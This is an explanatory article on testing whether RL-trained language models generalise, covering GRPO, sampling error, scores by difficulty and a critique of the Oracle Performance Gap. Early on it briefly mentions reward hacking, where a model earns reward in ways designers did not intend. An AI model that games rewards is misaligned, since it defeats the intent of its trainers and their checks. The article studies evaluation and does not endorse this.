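# Evaluating how RL-trained models generalise: test designs beyond a single benchmark score

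## Reinforcement learning, benchmark scores and generalisation

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of training methods in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned higher rewards. For a long time, researchers developed it mainly on board games, video games and simulated robots. AI companies now also apply it to large language models, after a much longer first phase in which the model learns to predict text. This later phase is called RL post-training. It suits mathematics and programming especially well because a computer can check whether an answer is right.

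The usual evidence that reinforcement learning has worked is a benchmark score, the percentage of a fixed set of problems that the model answers correctly. People who train a model on competition mathematics almost always want it to reason better about other things, and they take the score as a sign that it does. Generalisation is the extent to which learning on one set of problems carries over to different ones. A single score on problems much like those in the training data provides little evidence about it.

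### How a model learns from a checked answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the trainer stores a question and its final answer, but no worked solution. For example, the question might be how many positive whole numbers divide 360, with 24 as the stored answer. The model writes out some reasoning and a final answer, and a program compares that answer with the stored one.

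The best-known account of the method is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. R1-Zero had to give its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could check it. For programming problems, the checker ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network as the judge on these tasks because it had found such judges open to reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way the designers did not intend.

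The checks still have to change the model somehow, and that is the job of an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to every question. Suppose that 4 of its 16 answers to the divisor question are 24. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes the reward as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, which makes the average reward of this group 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each answer then receives an "advantage":

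advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A correct answer gets 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. GRPO adjusts the model's parameters to make every token (a word or piece of a word) in the correct answers slightly more probable and every token in the wrong answers slightly less probable. It also clips the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, with 32 questions in each.

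In GRPO, an answer's value depends entirely on the other answers to the same question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, which is why the method needs so many samples per question. If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO's design therefore favours problems that the model can already sometimes solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) shows that when a model solves a problem only a few per cent of the time, a group of 16 answers contains a success less than half the time. On problems that the model solved between one and six times in eight attempts, its success rate rose by 16 to 18 percentage points by their next appearance in training, compared with 5 points and 2 points at the two ends of the range.

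In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by contrast, the trainer supplies a full solution (360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, so the number of divisors is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24) and the model learns to reproduce it token by token. *DeepSeekMath* describes both methods with one formula, in which each training step adjusts the probabilities of the tokens in a text, and a weight sets the direction and strength of the adjustment. In SFT the text comes from a fixed dataset and the weight is always 1, whereas in GRPO the model produces the text and the weight depends on the reward and can be negative. SFT can therefore teach the model a solution it would never have written, while GRPO can only make the solutions it does write more or less likely.

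SFT does not necessarily generalise better than RL. *What Outcome RL Buys* reports that training on a teacher's derivation raised the solve rate from 12% to 59% on the problems it covered, but did not improve it on neighbouring problems. DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero because it hypothesised that human reasoning patterns would limit the model's exploration.

### Splits, pass@1 and the size of the error

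A model could earn its reward on the divisor question by memorising "24". To detect this, benchmark makers divide their problems into a training split and a test split that the trainer must not use. When both splits come from the same source, the test is in-distribution. A test is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its problems differ from the training problems in some stated way, such as being harder or coming from another subject.

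*DeepSeekMath*, an early example, reports both in-distribution and out-of-distribution results. Its RL stage used about 144,000 questions related to two English-language benchmarks, GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) and MATH (competition problems). After RL, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose on two Chinese-language benchmarks that the RL stage had left out, from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%. The gains outside the training distribution were about as large as those inside it, which is encouraging. But the two distributions differed mostly in language, and the model had already gone through SFT on a broader set of questions before RL. Out-of-distribution tests can be close to the training data or far from it, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing how much the two differ.

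The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, evaluators often sample several per problem and average. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero went from a pass@1 of 15.6% to 77.9% over its training. (A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, and researchers use it to ask whether training has added new abilities.)

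Such figures carry a sampling error, because a different draw of problems from the same source would have produced a different score. If a model answers n problems once each and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

AIME has 30 problems a year. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 0.09. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 32% to 68%, so two models that differ by five points may well be equally good. Averaging over many answers per problem removes the noise from the model's own randomness, but not the noise from having only 30 problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to run and report language model evaluations so that this noise stays small. R1-Zero's rise of 62 points is far too large to be sampling noise. However, the standard error covers only the sampling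 of problems from this one source. A test with a million AIME-style questions would have almost no sampling error, but it would not show how well a model does on other kinds of problems.

### Two models with the same average

Even within one source, an average discards a lot of information. In a hypothetical example, two models trained from the same starting model with different RL methods are tested on 300 problems.

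| Difficulty (100 problems each) | Starting model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 95% | 65% |
| Medium | 30% | 55% | 50% |
| Hard | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Average | 30% | 50% | 50% |

Both models gained 20 points. Model A became reliable on problems the starting model could already solve some of the time, but it still fails every hard problem. Model B barely improved on the easy problems and now solves a third of the hard ones. Which model scores higher depends on the mix of easy and hard problems in the test. B would lead 46% to 38% if there were twice as many hard problems, and A would lead 61% to 54% if there were twice as many easy ones.

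Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) make this point formally in *On the Measure of a Model*. They describe a model by a curve ψ(h), its expected success on tasks of difficulty h, and show that a rule based only on the mean can give the same score to models with different curves. Such a rule therefore cannot predict what happens when the range of difficulty shifts. The argument is sound, but their remedy is less convincing. They reduce the curve to a single number called generality, the inverse of how widely a model's successes spread along the difficulty scale. With the three levels numbered 1 to 3, generality is higher for Model A because its successes sit close together at the easy end, so the measure favours a model that fails predictably. Reporting a profile, the full set of scores by level, avoids this problem but is less precise. With a third of the problems in each level, the standard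 error of each level's score is about 1.7 times that of the overall score at the same accuracy.

Real training runs can look a lot like Model A. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) examined the RL training of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, whose AIME 2025 score rose during training. He split the 30 questions by how well the starting model had done on them. He labelled a question hard if the starting model failed it in all 32 attempts, and divided the rest evenly into medium and easy. The hard, medium and easy groups started with a pass@1 of 0%, 3.8% and 22.7%. Most of the improvement came from the easy group, and the trained model still failed most of the hard questions in all 32 attempts.

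Thirty questions in three groups is thin evidence, but the way he formed the groups biases the test against his finding. Some questions must have landed in the hard group through bad luck, and results on those would have seemed to improve on a second try even without training. The result is also expected from GRPO's arithmetic, because sampled answers to a question produce no training signal when all of them are wrong.

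An average score can also hide progress. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) agrees that RLVR mainly improves performance on easy and already familiar problems. But it also reports that models trained only on hard problems came to solve more problems that had been out of reach, while gradually forgetting easy ones. These losses can offset the gains in the average, so someone watching only the overall score might stop a training run that was working as intended.

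### Judging a model and judging a method

The tests discussed so far evaluate a finished model. Its parameters are fixed, and anyone who can send it questions can test it. Many researchers instead want to know whether a learning algorithm, such as GRPO, is any good. The accuracy measured for an algorithm is that of the models it produces, which varies with the starting model, the training data and the random numbers used in the run. To evaluate the algorithm, a researcher therefore has to train models with it, preferably more than once.

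Many questions about generalisation, such as whether a model can handle a type of problem that its training never included, can only be answered if one knows what the training included. Companies seldom publish that, so in several evaluation designs the researchers train their own models and choose the training data. Their findings concern a method under certain conditions, and applying them to a commercial model trained on far more data takes further argument.

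RL researchers nonetheless usually compare algorithms by their benchmark performance. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in RL, surveyed the RL papers at NeurIPS 2022, a major machine-learning conference, and found that 91% of the empirical ones used performance evaluation. In the standard protocol it describes, researchers propose an algorithm and show that it beats existing ones on benchmark problems.

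Readers learn very little from such a win, according to Vinitsky (2026) in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm from around 2016, is still heavily used in lightly altered forms, even though researchers have published many supposed improvements in the decade since. (GRPO is a version of PPO without the extra network that estimates how well an answer is going.) Vinitsky argues that this is because the field has no agreed way of judging from benchmark results which algorithm is better. Part of the problem is statistical, but the larger part is that every paper proposing an RL algorithm makes a claim about generalisation, usually an implicit one.

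Vinitsky argues that nobody cares about Atari games or GSM8K for their own sake. A better result on them matters only because of an unstated assumption that the improvement will transfer to some other problem, which he calls the "hidden challenge problem". Since no one has specified that problem, no one can check the assumption. He concludes that a sensible reader takes the idea from a paper, ignores the numbers and keeps using PPO, which has succeeded in games, robotics and language models. He thinks new techniques such as GRPO are adopted only when they arrive with a striking new capability, and that each of them might do worse than existing methods on the next problem.

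Vinitsky contrasts this with computer vision, whose standard benchmark, ImageNet, was interesting in itself and resembled other tasks people cared about. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), one neural network's victory on ImageNet in 2012 set off the deep learning boom. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) had already raised the question of whether RL benchmarks represent any wider set of problems.

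Vinitsky's explanation for PPO's survival is a conjecture, and PPO may simply be hard to beat. But his claim about hidden targets does not depend on that explanation, and it also applies to finished language models whenever a developer presents a mathematics score as evidence of general reasoning. It applies less to someone who wants competition problems solved, because for that person the benchmark and the target are the same. Vinitsky proposes that researchers rank algorithms over a very large number of benchmarks, which would take a lot of compute. A more modest response is to state the target, or at least one way it differs from the training problems, and then measure performance across that difference.

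### What game-playing research had already tried

In the classic Atari benchmark, an agent trains and is tested on the same games, where it meets nearly identical situations over and over. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. Because the supply of levels is practically endless, an agent can train on a fixed number of them and be tested on new ones.

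In the Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels. With small sets, agents did far better on the training levels than on new ones, and in some games closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In a second experiment, the agents always met the same levels in the same order, roughly as in Atari. They became competent at the first several levels, and their training scores improved steadily. When the researchers shuffled the order, performance collapsed. The study showed that an agent can look skilled on the levels it trained on while having learned almost nothing about the game.

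Procgen's test levels come from the same generator as its training levels, so in language-model terms it is a well-made in-distribution test. It doesn't measure how an agent would perform in a game outside the benchmark's sixteen.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) presents another alternative to a single score. Its suite, bsuite, is a collection of small experiments that each test one issue, such as memory or exploration, and produce a score between 0 and 1. A chart shows an agent's results on seven core capabilities side by side. Osband and colleagues intended bsuite for diagnosis and explicitly not as a leaderboard.

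In bsuite's memory experiment, an agent sees one of two cues at the start of an episode and must act on it between 1 and 100 steps later. An agent trained with the A2C algorithm did well up to 30 steps and was close to random guessing beyond that, because its training procedure passed learning signals back through exactly 30 steps. An average over all lengths would have hidden this sharp limit and made the agent look mediocre at remembering. bsuite established that separate scores for separate capabilities, each measured over a range of sizes, can show where an agent fails and sometimes why.

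Evaluations of RL-trained language models now distinguish more aspects of generalisation. Some vary the difficulty of the problems or their distance from the training problems, from light rewording to changed numbers and changed rules. Some ask a model to combine skills that it learned separately, or to find a method that it has not used before. Others give separate scores for planning, knowledge and individual steps, or examine the strategy behind a correct answer. Researchers also test models on other subjects and in unfamiliar environments, and check whether a model that behaved well on its training tasks, without cheating or deceiving, continues to do so elsewhere.

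## Checking whether an existing benchmark measures generalisation

Benchmark makers hold out a test split because they expect a model to find unseen problems harder than problems it has practised on. A researcher can check whether this is true of a particular benchmark by training one model on the training split and another on the test split, then testing both on the test split. If the second model scores no higher, the first was evidently not disadvantaged by not having seen the test problems.

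Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, ran this check on four benchmarks and found almost no advantage for models trained with RL. They conclude that a held-out test split no longer adequately measures generalisation. They also report tests graded by difficulty and by distance from the training problems, and one whose problems state deliberately false rules. The check is simple and worth repeating on other benchmarks, but the results support narrower conclusions than the paper draws.

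### The Oracle Performance Gap

Chen and colleagues call the model trained on the test split the oracle. They define the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) as

OPG = (oracle's score − ordinary model's score) / oracle's score

Both scores are pass@1 on the test split, and both models are trained from the same starting model with the same algorithm. The paper takes a large gap to mean that the test is challenging because it contains something a model cannot learn from the training split. It takes a gap near or below zero to mean that the test does not distinguish generalisation from simple pattern matching.

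The starting models were the 3-billion-parameter (3B) and 7-billion-parameter (7B) versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH, HeadQA (multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams) and DeepScaler (about 40,000 mathematics problems from competitions and other collections). The RL algorithm was GRPO, with five answers per question and five passes through the data. Each score is the mean of ten evaluation runs.

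On GSM8K, the 3B model scored 87.04% after RL on the training split and 87.98% after RL on the test split. Dividing the 0.94-point difference by 87.98 gives an OPG of 1.07%. For comparison, the researchers also computed the gap for SFT on a teacher model's worked solutions to the training problems.

| Benchmark | Size | Starting model | RL on training split | RL on test split | OPG, RL | OPG, SFT |
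|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.20 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00% | 22.45% |
| MATH | 7B | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% | 34.58% |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.02 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07% | 4.75% |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% | 4.66% |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.38 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.77% | 16.50% |
| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66% | 36.04% |
| HeadQA | 3B | 54.96 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49% | 25.00% |
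| HeadQA | 7B | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% | 32.01% |

The RL gaps all lie within about one per cent of zero, while the SFT gaps run from about 5% to 36%.

Gaps this small are easy to mismeasure. In the first version of the study, released under the same title (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the 7B gap on DeepScaler was −5.07%, so the ordinary model appeared to beat the one trained on the test set. That version reported no repeated runs. With ten evaluation runs the gap became 0.66%, though repeating the evaluation does not remove variation between training runs.

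### What a small gap can mean

People normally hope for a small difference between practised and new problems. On HeadQA, the 7B model's score rose from 52.24% to 75.20% on questions left out of its RL training, and training on those questions would have added only 0.4 points. This can be described as very good generalisation to new questions from the same source. Chen and colleagues instead call the two splits redundant, meaning so alike that training on one is as good as training on the other. Both descriptions fit the data, since a random split of one source is supposed to produce two similar halves. A near-zero OPG is therefore not evidence that the learning is shallow, but it also doesn't show how the model would perform on problems from other sources.

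The oracle also scores well below what a model could reach by memorising the test, although the paper presents it as that upper bound. GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the model already produces. After five passes over the MATH test problems, the 3B oracle still got more than a third of them wrong. On DeepScaler it got about two thirds wrong. A model that had memorised the answers would score close to 100%. RL is a poor way to memorise answers, which is probably part of the reason that RL models gain so little from training on the test.

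The formula itself makes the gap look small. OPG divides by the oracle's whole score, most of which the starting model already had. On GSM8K the 3B starting model scored 83.02%, so the oracle gained only 4.96 points from its training. The 0.94 points that separate it from the ordinary model are about 19% of that gain, which sounds rather different from 1.07%. A better denominator would be the oracle's gain:

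(oracle's score − ordinary model's score) / (oracle's score − starting model's score)

This change matters less for the other benchmarks. The share is about 4% for the 7B model on both GSM8K and DeepScaler, 2% to 3% on HeadQA, and close to zero on MATH. On DeepScaler, the 3B oracle gained 1.57 points, too little to calculate a meaningful share. So the finding mostly holds under a fairer formula, except on GSM8K at 3B.

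The amount of practice also complicates the comparison, since a training split is usually much larger than a test split. Chen and colleagues addressed this by also training on 10%, 20% and 50% of the training data, and they report that the gap stayed low throughout. It did on MATH, where a tenth of the training split was enough to bring the 7B model to 73.64%, against 74.00% for the oracle. The gap was larger on GSM8K. That benchmark has about 8,500 problems, of which 1,319 form the test split, so a fifth of the training split is roughly as large as the test split. The 3B model trained on that fifth scored 83.93%, barely above the starting model. Its OPG was 4.6%, and it missed 82% of the oracle's gain. For the 7B model, the OPG was 2.5% and the missed share was 66%.

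So with equal amounts of practice, seeing the GSM8K test problems did help. The 4.6% gap is also nearly identical to SFT's gap on GSM8K, and the paper treats SFT's gap as the normal sign of a test that is hard to generalise to.

The SFT comparison has a more basic flaw. Five of the eight SFT oracles score below the starting model, even though they were trained on the test set. On GSM8K, the 3B model fell from 83.02% to 68.05%. Two more, on HeadQA, match the starting model to the second decimal place, which may be a copying error. Only one of the eight improved, by about a point. The SFT models trained on the training split did worse still. The 34.58% gap on MATH compares an oracle that had dropped from 68.80% to 64.20% with a model that had dropped to 42.00%. This SFT run damaged both models, and the gap mostly reflects how much more it damaged the second, so it doesn't show what a healthy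 generalisation gap looks like.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the near-zero gaps were specific to one algorithm, model family or subject. They repeated the measurement with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and with Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. They added three benchmarks outside mathematics: HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several documents), MedQA (medicine) and LogiQA (logic). They varied the penalty that keeps a model close to its reference copy and the settings that control how randomly it samples. None of these 24 extra comparisons gave a gap above 1.6%.

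That answers the objection well. The gap is small across a wide range of conditions, and it seems real because the oracle came out ahead in all 24. But the extra results don't include the starting models' scores, so we can't tell what share of the gain the oracle's advantage represents, and repeating a measurement can't settle how to interpret it. The researchers also argue that contamination of the starting model can't explain the small gaps, because RL improved its score. This argument is weaker, since a model that had already seen part of a test could still improve on the rest.

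The abstract goes further and suggests that the benchmarks cannot reliably distinguish additional progress. OPG is the wrong measure for that claim because it compares two sets of training problems under one algorithm, whereas a leaderboard compares models or algorithms on one set of test problems. On MATH, the gap is zero at both sizes, yet the 7B and 3B models' test scores still differ by more than nine points. DeepScaler also leaves plenty of room for progress, since even the better oracle fails more than half of its problems.

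### Five models trained on five difficulty levels

If an overall score hides failures on hard problems, separate scores for each difficulty level should expose them. Chen and colleagues sorted MATH problems into five levels, from one- or two-step applications of a basic rule (Level 1) to reasoning from first principles (Level 5). They used RL to train five specialist models, each on a single level, and then scored each specialist on the training problems of all five levels. The table gives the 7B model's accuracy on each level, in per cent:

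| RL training on | 1 (easiest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (hardest) | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 52.0 | 78.6 |
| Level 2 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 79.6 |
| Level 3 | 95.5 | 91.0 | 83.5 | 72.5 | 56.5 | 79.8 |
| Level 4 | 93.5 | 88.5 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |
| Level 5 | 94.5 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 73.0 | 64.0 | 80.1 |
| Starting model | 95.5 | 87.5 | 76.5 | 74.0 | 52.0 | 77.1 |

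(The paper prints 77.6 as the starting model's average, but the five scores average 77.1.)

The specialists' average scores differ by only 1.5 points, but their Level 5 scores range from 52% to 64%. At each level, the researchers compared that level's specialist with the mean of the other four. The specialist led by 2.6 points at Level 1 and by 9.1 points at Level 5. The researchers conclude that the oracle gap remained and that averaging had hidden it.

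Each specialist had trained on the problems from its own level, so the 64% is a score on training problems. A second experiment used a fresh test with equal numbers of problems from each level. The model trained on Level 5 solved 52.5% of the Level 5 problems, compared with 50% for both the Level 1 specialist and the starting model. Scores in this test move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems per level, so the difference is a single problem. Most of the divergence in the table comes from which models had trained on the hard problems. A smaller part may reflect ability, since among the four models that had not trained on Level 5, the Level 5 score rises from 52% to 57% as the training level gets closer to 5.

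Chen and colleagues also conclude from the table that training on hard problems carries over to easy ones, but not the reverse, because the Level 5 specialist scores 94.5% on Level 1 while the Level 1 specialist scores only 52% on Level 5. These accuracies reflect the difficulty of the problems, since the starting model already scored 95.5% on Level 1 and 52% on Level 5. Compared with that model, the Level 5 specialist lost one point on Level 1, and the Level 1 specialist's score on Level 5 was unchanged. Averaged over the four levels each had not trained on, the Level 1 specialist gained 1.5 points and the Level 5 specialist gained 0.75.

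The first version of the paper had a more extreme form of the same problem. Chen and colleagues averaged each specialist's accuracy on the other four levels and showed that this average rose steadily with the difficulty of the training data. It would have risen even without training, because the Level 1 specialist's average leaves out the easiest level and the Level 5 specialist's leaves out the hardest. The untrained 7B model's average, calculated the same way, would rise from 72.5% to 83.4%. The 2026 version dropped this measure.

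The fresh test gives the claim some support, mainly for the smaller model. The 3B models trained on Level 4 or Level 5 both solved 78.5% of the 200 problems, compared with 72% for the one trained on Level 1 and 69% for the starting model. At 7B, the models trained on Levels 4 and 5 solved 81% and 81.5%, and the other two solved 79%, a difference of four or five problems. However, the researchers chose the saved copy of each trained model that scored best on this same test, which inflates the trained models' scores relative to the starting model's. The 3B starting model's 22.5% on Level 5 also looks like bad luck, because the same model solved 43.5% of the Level 5 problems in the other experiment. The averages did separate the models in this test, so it is not an example of an average hiding a difference.

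None of this counts against reporting scores by difficulty. The practice has a stronger justification in the mathematics of averages, which Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, worked out in more detail. Suppose that every problem has a difficulty z between 0 and 1, and that Δ(z) is one model's lead over another at that difficulty. The lead on a benchmark of n problems is then

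D = (1/n) × (Δ(z₁) + Δ(z₂) + … + Δ(zₙ))

On another mix of difficulties, the lead differs from D by at most L × W. Here L is the steepest rate at which Δ changes along the scale, and W is the average distance the benchmark's problems would have to shift to match that mix.

For MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, W is 0.164 when the desired mix is an even spread. If one model's lead changes steadily by 20 points between the easiest and hardest problems, L is 0.2 and the benchmark can misstate the lead by up to 3.3 points. Of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues measured, ten had a W of at least 0.10.

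A benchmark can also have no problems in part of the difficulty range. The 30 problems of AIME 2024 have one gap covering 18% of the difficulty scale. A model could improve on problems of that difficulty without its score changing, and sampling more answers to the same 30 problems would not reveal the improvement. Sun and colleagues filled such gaps by having a language model rewrite existing problems, estimating the difficulty of each rewrite from other models' answers, and having people check the result. Their extended version of AIME 2024 has 50 problems. A profile of scores by difficulty can't show improvement at a level with no problems, so the benchmark's coverage of the scale needs checking first.

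### Ways of defining difficulty

A profile also depends on how difficulty is measured. The most familiar measure is a human label, such as a school grade, an expert's rating or the number of steps in a solution. Such labels are easy for readers to interpret and do not change when a new model comes out, but they predict models' failures badly. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared human measures with difficulties estimated from the answers of more than 4,000 language models per benchmark. The number of reasoning steps correlated moderately with model-estimated difficulty on GSM8K (0.49) and not at all on MATH (−0.08). Most other human measures did little better.

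Competition ratings seem to predict models' accuracy somewhat better. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of −0.52 between models' accuracy and the difficulty ratings of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. By contrast, *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that only 3 of 12 models became steadily less accurate as questions about Indian financial regulation went from easy to hard, as labelled by annotators.

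Chen and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assign the levels by applying a written rubric. This takes little effort and is repeatable, but a language model's difficulty ratings need checking. When *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) asked language models directly what percentage of pupils would solve a school mathematics problem, the answers barely correlated with real pupils' results (between −0.14 and 0.14). Ranking problems for other models is a different task from predicting children's mistakes, and here the levels pass the most obvious check, since the 7B starting model's accuracy falls at every step, from 95.5% on Level 1 to 52% on Level 5. The labels evidently capture something that makes problems hard for this model, though not necessarily for people.

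A more direct method is to divide the problems by the starting model's pass rate, its share of correct answers over repeated attempts. This suits GRPO especially well because the pass rate determines whether a problem provides any training signal. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) divided MATH-500 this way for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In 32 attempts at each problem, the model solved 410 problems at least once but no more than three quarters of the time, and never solved 63. The remaining 27 were so easy that every training method soon scored over 95% on them. For this model, the never-solved problems count for only about an eighth of the overall score.

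Pass rates estimated from only 8 or 16 answers fluctuate considerably even when the model does not change (*DRIFT*, 2026). A problem that a model solves 5% of the time has a 66% chance of going unsolved in 8 attempts, a 19% chance in 32, and almost no chance in 128. Length limits can also make a problem look harder than it is by cutting off an answer before the model reaches the solution. *POPE* (2026) therefore let its model write up to 32,000 tokens and used as many as 128 attempts before counting a problem as hard.

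Using the same answers to sort problems and to score them also makes unlucky problems seem to improve, a bias that Noukhovitch's AIME groups shared. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids it by using the first 16 of 32 answers per problem to determine the level and the other 16 to calculate the score.

A pass rate belongs to one model, so two studies with different starting models mean different things by "hard". Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gets around this by using many models at once. In its simplest form it gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b, and sets the chance of a correct answer to

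1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The method estimates each model's ability and each problem's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the models' results. Its formula assumes that a model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty succeeds half the time. Kordi and colleagues used this formula, as did Sun and colleagues, who applied it to 12 models of very different sizes for most of their benchmarks. It places all problems on one scale, but that scale depends on the models used and may shift as models change.

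When a program generates the problems, one of its parameters can set their difficulty. In the bsuite memory experiment, this parameter was the number of steps between the cue and the decision. Such a parameter is exact and needs no measurement, and researchers can raise it far beyond the training range. However, it only exists for generated tasks, and equal increases in it may not produce equal increases in difficulty. Problems with the same setting can also differ in difficulty. Sun and colleagues measured BIG-Bench Hard puzzles that involve three, five or seven objects, and found that the 250 puzzles of each size varied in difficulty for models.

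A study's practical advice can depend on how it defines "hard". Chen and colleagues recommend including more difficult problems in training, but the 7B starting model already solved about half of their Level 5 problems, so by pass rate these were medium problems. Their advice is therefore compatible with the results of *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, where GRPO worked best on problems of medium pass rate, and training only on the hard group lowered average scores by 1 to 11 points compared with training on everything.

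Kordi and colleagues' own training experiment gives little support to a general rule that models generalise from easy problems to hard ones, or from hard to easy. They divided each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. The models improved mostly on groups of similar difficulty. On more distant groups they improved less, and sometimes did worse than before training. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on the hardest group reduced accuracy on easier ones. The experiment used SFT, which may well generalise differently from RL. But its design is more informative than testing five specialist models partly on their own training problems, because it has twice as many difficulty levels, reports gains instead of accuracies, and leaves out the group each model trained on.

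### Distance from the training problems

Difficulty is only one way in which test problems can differ from training problems. In another of their tests, Chen and colleagues tried to measure difference in general. They used a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The distance between two problems is then

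distance = 1 − cos(angle between their embeddings)

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction.

The researchers embedded 44,785 problems from their benchmarks and grouped them into three clusters. They trained a model with RL on only the 2,000 problems closest to the centre of one cluster. They sorted the remaining 42,785 problems by distance from the centre of the training set, split them into five equal bins, and drew 80 test problems from each. The table gives the gain over the starting model in percentage points.

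| Model | Bin 1 (nearest) | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 (farthest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The gain shrinks with distance from the training distribution and then becomes a loss. Chen and colleagues call this a performance inversion and take it as confirmation that training on a narrow distribution can make a model worse outside it.

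Each bin has 80 problems, so one problem is worth 1.25 points and the reversal amounts to two problems for the 7B model and three for the 3B model. If the trained and starting models had different results on ten of the 80 problems, the standard error of the difference would be √10/80, or about 4 points. The 95% interval around the 7B model's −2.5 would then run from roughly −10 to +5. The data are compatible with RL having had no effect on accuracy on the farthest problems, or having slightly improved it.

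The decline is better supported than the reversal. The gains fall at every step for both model sizes, and five unrelated numbers would be in strictly falling order only once in 120 times. But the two models are not independent evidence, because they come from the same family, were trained on the same 2,000 problems and were presumably evaluated on the same test. The benefit of this training probably faded with distance. Showing that the training became harmful would require several hundred problems in the farthest bin, and preferably more than one training run.

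Even the decline may be due to difficulty rather than distance. In the first version, Chen and colleagues measured distance on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, and the gains for a single model were +17.5, +0.75, 0, −1.25 and −2.5 from the nearest bin to the farthest. The starting model's accuracy was 28.75% in the nearest bin and rose to 47.5% in the farthest, so the large gain appeared where the model had the most room to improve. The 2026 version improves the distance measure by using the full embeddings, but it reports only the gains, so readers can no longer check whether difficulty changed along with distance. Matching the bins on the starting model's pass rate would have separated the effects of difficulty and distance.

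It is also doubtful whether embedding distance measures the kind of difference that matters. The clearest evidence comes from Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*. They built four sets of 500 problems by crossing two topics, probability and combinatorics, with two methods of solution. One method is to find a quantity that stays constant, and the other is to count the same collection in two ways. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. For each test set, they compared the copy trained on the same method but the other topic with the copy trained on the same topic but the other method. Each training set was used once in each role, so the overall result could not come from one set being better training material.

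Training on problems that shared the test problems' method helped more than training on problems that shared their topic in all 20 combinations of model and test set, by 10.8 points on average. Yet the same-topic set was closer to the test problems in nearest-neighbour embedding similarity (0.739 against 0.705). In a second experiment, with number theory and geometry and two other methods, the same-method advantage was 14.3 points, although the same-topic set was closer by an even wider margin (0.727 against 0.544). For one of the models, Qwen3-4B, training on the same-topic set in the first experiment lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, while training on the same-method set raised it by 9.9.

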